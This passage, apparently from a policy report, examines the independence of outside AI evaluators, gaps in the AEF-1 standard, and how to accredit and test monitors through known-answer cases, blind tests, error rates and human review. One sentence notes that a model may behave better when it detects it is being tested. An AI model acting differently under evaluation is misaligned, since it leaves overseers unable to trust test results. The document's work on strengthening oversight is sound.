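The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has tried to define what makes an evaluator independent. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatures at publication, states that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The Forum also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. An earlier Forum standard, AEF-1, gives a checklist for describing the conditions of an evaluation.

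Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. Its rules about money also don't cover an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

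To illustrate this, Bak-Coleman invents a case the rules would permit, in which an evaluator's family founded and funded the company under review. Some real arrangements are similar enough to raise concern. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its work at OpenAI, and according to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum that wrote the standard. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

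Testers' wish to be invited back may be the hardest of these conflicts to remove, because it affects even a charity that takes no fee. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. A legal right of access would weaken the incentive to please the company, since it could not punish a critical report by cutting off access. Illinois's law would help less, because a company that must hire an auditor may still be able to choose a more lenient one the next year.

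### Testing the checkers

Huo (2026), in the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, finds open questions about the state of the science, in addition to doubts about evaluators' independence. An independent checker with a bad method can do damage, for example by announcing a decline that never happened.

Accreditation could reassure the public, but the Frontier Model Forum says standards for qualifying assessors are still at an early stage. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. To learn how often a monitor is right, an accrediting body would have to test it on cases whose answers the body already knows. A certificate based on staff qualifications and written procedures would not show this.

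Those cases must include systems that work properly, which AuditBench lacks. Suppose a monitor finds all 20 planted faults in an accreditation test and flags none of 60 working systems. With 95 per cent confidence, its sensitivity is at least 86 per cent and its false-alarm rate is below about 5 per cent. If it were licensed on that result and then checked 200 services, of which 10 had got worse, it could still wrongly flag about nine of the other 190, nearly as many as the real declines. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent would require testing the monitor on about 300 working systems without a false alarm.

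A monitor may also try harder in an examination than in its daily work, just as a model may behave better when it detects a test. Blind tests avoid this problem. For example, a company that hosts an open-weight model could switch to a lower-precision copy on dates it had deposited with a third party, then compare those dates with the dates of the monitor's alarms. For a closed model, only the developer could arrange such a test, and it would have to warn or compensate any real customers who received the worse version.

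Monitors should publish the resulting error rates with every finding, along with the date they were measured. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, for other evaluators to replicate it. OpenAI asks for the exact claim tested and evidence that the result is valid. A daily tracker could easily provide both by replacing "pass rate down four points" with "pass rate down four points on these 50 tasks, measured by a test that would miss a fall of this size nearly half the time".

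Replication by a second party is much more useful if it changes the method, because repeating the same test also repeats any errors caused by broken tasks or the judge model. The second party should use different tasks, a different account and, if possible, a program or a person instead of a judge model.

The provider should also have a chance to reply before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured way to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. A reply can improve the evidence for both sides, as it did when a member of the Claude Code team responded to MarginLab's finding by disclosing a fault. But the reply should have a deadline, perhaps a few days if the fault is still affecting users, and the checker should publish on time even if the company hasn't replied.

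Finally, a person should examine an automated finding before anyone takes a serious step based on it. Software can safely rerun a test after an alarm without human approval, but someone needs to read the transcripts and confirm the failure before a public accusation, a cancelled contract or a fine. Roseville's police already do something similar with every plate alert.

A reviewer who sees only a judge model's verdict and a plausible explanation will probably approve most verdicts, so the reviewer also needs the original output and the standard it supposedly broke. The monitor's operator can test the review by occasionally mixing in flags known to be false and counting how many the reviewer rejects.
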